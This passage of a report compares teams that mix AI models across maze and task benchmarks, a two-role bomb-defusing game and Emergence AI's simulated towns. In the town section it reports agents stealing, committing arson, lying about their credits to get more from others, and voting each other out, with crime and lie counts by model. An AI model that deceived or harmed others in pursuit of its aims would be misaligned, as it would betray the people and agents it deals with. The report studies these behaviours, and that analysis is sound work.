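| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

Two copies of nano scored 0.352, so a strong partner raised its result well past the halfway point. None of the three mixed pairs scored as high as two copies of the stronger model. The three pairs had similar scores, although the stronger partners' own scores differed by as much as 0.13.

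Letting the stronger model open made almost no difference with Claude or DeepSeek, and GPT-5 did better when it went second. The advice from the mazes therefore isn't a general rule, and may apply mainly where the agents first have to build a shared picture, such as a map. The 32 tasks include path problems, so scoring these pairs separately by task type could test that idea.

### One sees the bomb, the other has the manual

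In the mazes, both agents did the same job. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) uses a video game that gives each player a different one. The Defuser sees a bomb covered in small puzzles and can press its buttons and cut its wires. The Expert has the manual but can't see the bomb. The Defuser has to describe the puzzles, and the Expert has to find the right page and reply with instructions.

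Pairs of copies of the same model defused none of the ten full-sized bombs in real time, while pairs of people defused 2.8 on average. To compare mixed pairs, the researchers made the game easier by giving each bomb only one puzzle and stopping the clock while the models were writing. They tested all 25 pairings of five models across the two roles, and success rates ranged from 6.4 to 40.9 per cent.

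| Defuser | Sonnet 4.6 as Expert | Gemini 3 Flash as Expert | GPT-5.2 as Expert | InternVL 3.5 as Expert | Qwen3.5 as Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 40.9% | 32.7% | 20.9% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.3% | 20.9% | 13.6% | 19.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4% | 33.6% | 38.2% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.9% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 16.4% | 11.8% | 12.7% | 11.8% | 10.9% |

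The best pairing was mixed, with Claude as Defuser and Gemini as Expert, but its lead over two Claudes was too small to be evidence of an advantage. Each pairing attempted 110 bombs, ten for each of eleven types of puzzle, and the mixed pair defused 45 while the two Claudes defused 43.

Which model takes which role has a much clearer effect. Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved 33.6 per cent of the bombs when GPT-5.2 was the Defuser and 13.6 per cent when they swapped. Averaged over all partners, GPT-5.2 was almost as good a Defuser as Claude but ranked third as an Expert, behind Gemini. Assigning roles from a single ranking of the models would therefore have put some of them in the wrong role.

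The choice of Defuser affected the result more than the choice of Expert. As Defuser, InternVL solved at most 12.7 per cent of the bombs and Qwen at most 16.4, whichever model advised them. InternVL named a button or wire that didn't exist in 28 per cent of its attempts to touch the bomb. Gemini 2.5 Pro's teammates in the Village also found that good instructions are of limited use to an agent that can't carry them out. A weak Expert lowered the score less, and Claude still solved 20.9 per cent of the bombs with InternVL advising it.

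Parekh and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning because it would have used up too much game time. The scores may therefore be low for models that normally reason at length. With reasoning on, the gap between roles could also change, since reasoning seems likely to help more with working through a manual than with reading a label.

### Does the weakest member set the limit?

For each experiment, this table compares the average result of mixed pairs with the averages for each member paired with a copy of itself. The first row covers the four widely used models from the mazes. "Weaker" and "stronger" refer to how well each member did with its own copy.

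| Experiment | Two copies of the weaker member | Midpoint | Mixed pair | Two copies of the stronger member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 32 tasks | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Bombs | 16% | 24% | 20% | 33% |

On average, the weaker member lowered the pair's result, but not to its own level. On the mazes and the 32 tasks, the mixed pairs scored closer to the stronger member than to the weaker one. However, Claude's grading problem makes the first row look better than it should. Without Claude, the mixed pairs in the mazes averaged 0.75, almost exactly midway between the weaker and stronger members.

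The mixed pairs did worst on the bombs, where they fell below the midpoint. If the games were independent, a gap of that size would come up by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The weaker member plausibly did more harm there because an Expert can't press the button for its partner, whereas a strong agent in a maze can propose every move.

These results favour a team made of copies of the best available model. That option is often unavailable, for example when two companies' agents have to deal with each other, or when nobody knows in advance which model is best for a job.

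In theory, a team that mixes model families should gain more from voting than a team of copies of one model, because its members are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents each answer a question correctly 70 per cent of the time and decide by majority vote. The majority is right 78 per cent of the time if they make mistakes independently, but only 70 per cent if they all make the same mistakes. The mixed team's advantage depends on its members being about equally good, since adding a much worse model can cancel the gain.

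The maze results give this idea some indirect support. Copies of one model had 40 per cent lower odds of disagreeing than mixed pairs. If half of the conversations between mixed pairs contained a disagreement, about 38 per cent of those between copies would. A disagreement gives a pair the chance to catch an error, as when Gemini wrongly rejected a move and Grok 3 mini rechecked the map with it until Gemini saw its mistake. But some disagreements are just misunderstandings about coordinates, which waste turns.

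In all three experiments, the agents have little chance to benefit from making different errors, because each has facts the other lacks. An agent can't easily correct a claim about squares or wires it can't see. A fairer test would give both agents the same information and ask them to check each other's work.

The Village is closer to that test because any agent can open a teammate's file. But AI Digest found that one agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village, which doesn't suggest a large benefit.

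### A town with four kinds of neighbour

Emergence AI's simulated towns come closer to the Village in length and size. The mixed town had three Gemini, three Grok, two GPT and two Claude agents. The company gave each agent a profession with its own aim, and the town had no common goal, so the agents weren't a team in the Village's sense. An agent needed credits to keep up its energy and died if it ran out. The others could also vote to remove it.

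*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper, reports that three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. If every agent had fared as its model did in its single-model town, the two Claudes and three Geminis would have survived and the other five agents would have died. The mixed town had two fewer survivors than that, but a difference that small in a single run means little.

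At least one agent died by being voted out. Emergence AI's blog post about the study, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, describes how a Gemini agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The survivors later tried to replace the agents they had lost. The town hall marked a proposal for a new agent called Lux as implemented, and the two Claude agents published a letter welcoming Lux, but the new agent never appeared.

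The blog post reports 352 crimes in the mixed town and the paper reports 237, and neither explains the difference. The paper counts only successful punches, thefts and arson, so the blog post's figure may include failed attempts, or the two figures may come from different runs. The paper is the better source because it breaks its total down by agent, and the agents' counts add up to that total.

Press accounts differ for simpler reasons. Fortune's article on the study, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026), gives Grok's 183 crimes as 180 in the headline. It also calls Claude's town the only one to keep both order and its whole population, which is easy to misread as saying that no other town kept all its agents. NDTV correctly reports that the Gemini town also kept all ten, despite its crime.

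Emergence AI ran each town several times but published figures from only one run of each. Akkil and colleagues say the general outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied. They also chose cheaper models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, so the results don't show how the developers' best models compare.

### Did the neighbours corrupt Claude?

The claim that Claude agents took up theft and intimidation in the mixed town comes from the blog post. The change looks much less dramatic in the paper's figures.

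| Model | Share of actions that were crimes, own town | Share in the mixed town | Crimes in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

The two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. Kade committed all three, two of which were thefts. Kade's assigned profession was to take risks that others avoided, but the agent with that job in the all-Claude town broke no rules, so the job alone can't explain the crimes. The paper's crime figures exclude intimidation, so the Claude agents may have threatened others more often than the table suggests. Still, three crimes by one agent are weak evidence that being around badly behaved agents changes Claude's behaviour.

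Grok's behaviour changed far more, and for the better. In the mixed town, its agents broke the rules about a tenth as often as in the all-Grok town, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to their mostly law-abiding neighbours. The comparison isn't exact, because the three Grok agents in the mixed town held only three of the ten professions and the all-Grok town lasted only four days. A fair test would keep an agent's profession the same and change only its neighbours.

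The model doesn't explain everything either. Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while the third committed three. With one run and only three Gemini agents, it's hard to say whether Gemini agents tend to behave badly towards others or whether these two got into a feud.

Mixing doesn't seem to have increased crime in the town as a whole. If each agent had committed as many crimes as the average agent in its model's own town, the total would have been about 260. The paper's count is slightly below that, but the blog post's is well above it. Crime in the mixed town levelled off partway through. The paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the blog post points out that seven agents had died by then.

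The Claude agents' record on honesty is evidence against the idea that mixing corrupted them. Agents in the all-Claude town lied more than agents in any other town, usually by claiming to have no credits left and asking others for some. The researchers confirmed 18 such lies by checking the town's accounts. At that rate, the two Claude agents in the mixed town would have told three or four, but the researchers confirmed none. Their method probably missed some lies, so the true number in the mixed town may not be zero.

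Lovely spent part of its time building a brick monument to dead agents. On the twelfth day it published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions, with four predictions to score later. Akkil and colleagues describe Lovely and Kade as running a research programme together. They base this on Lovely's article citing four earlier papers by residents of the town, but Kade had written only one of those papers.
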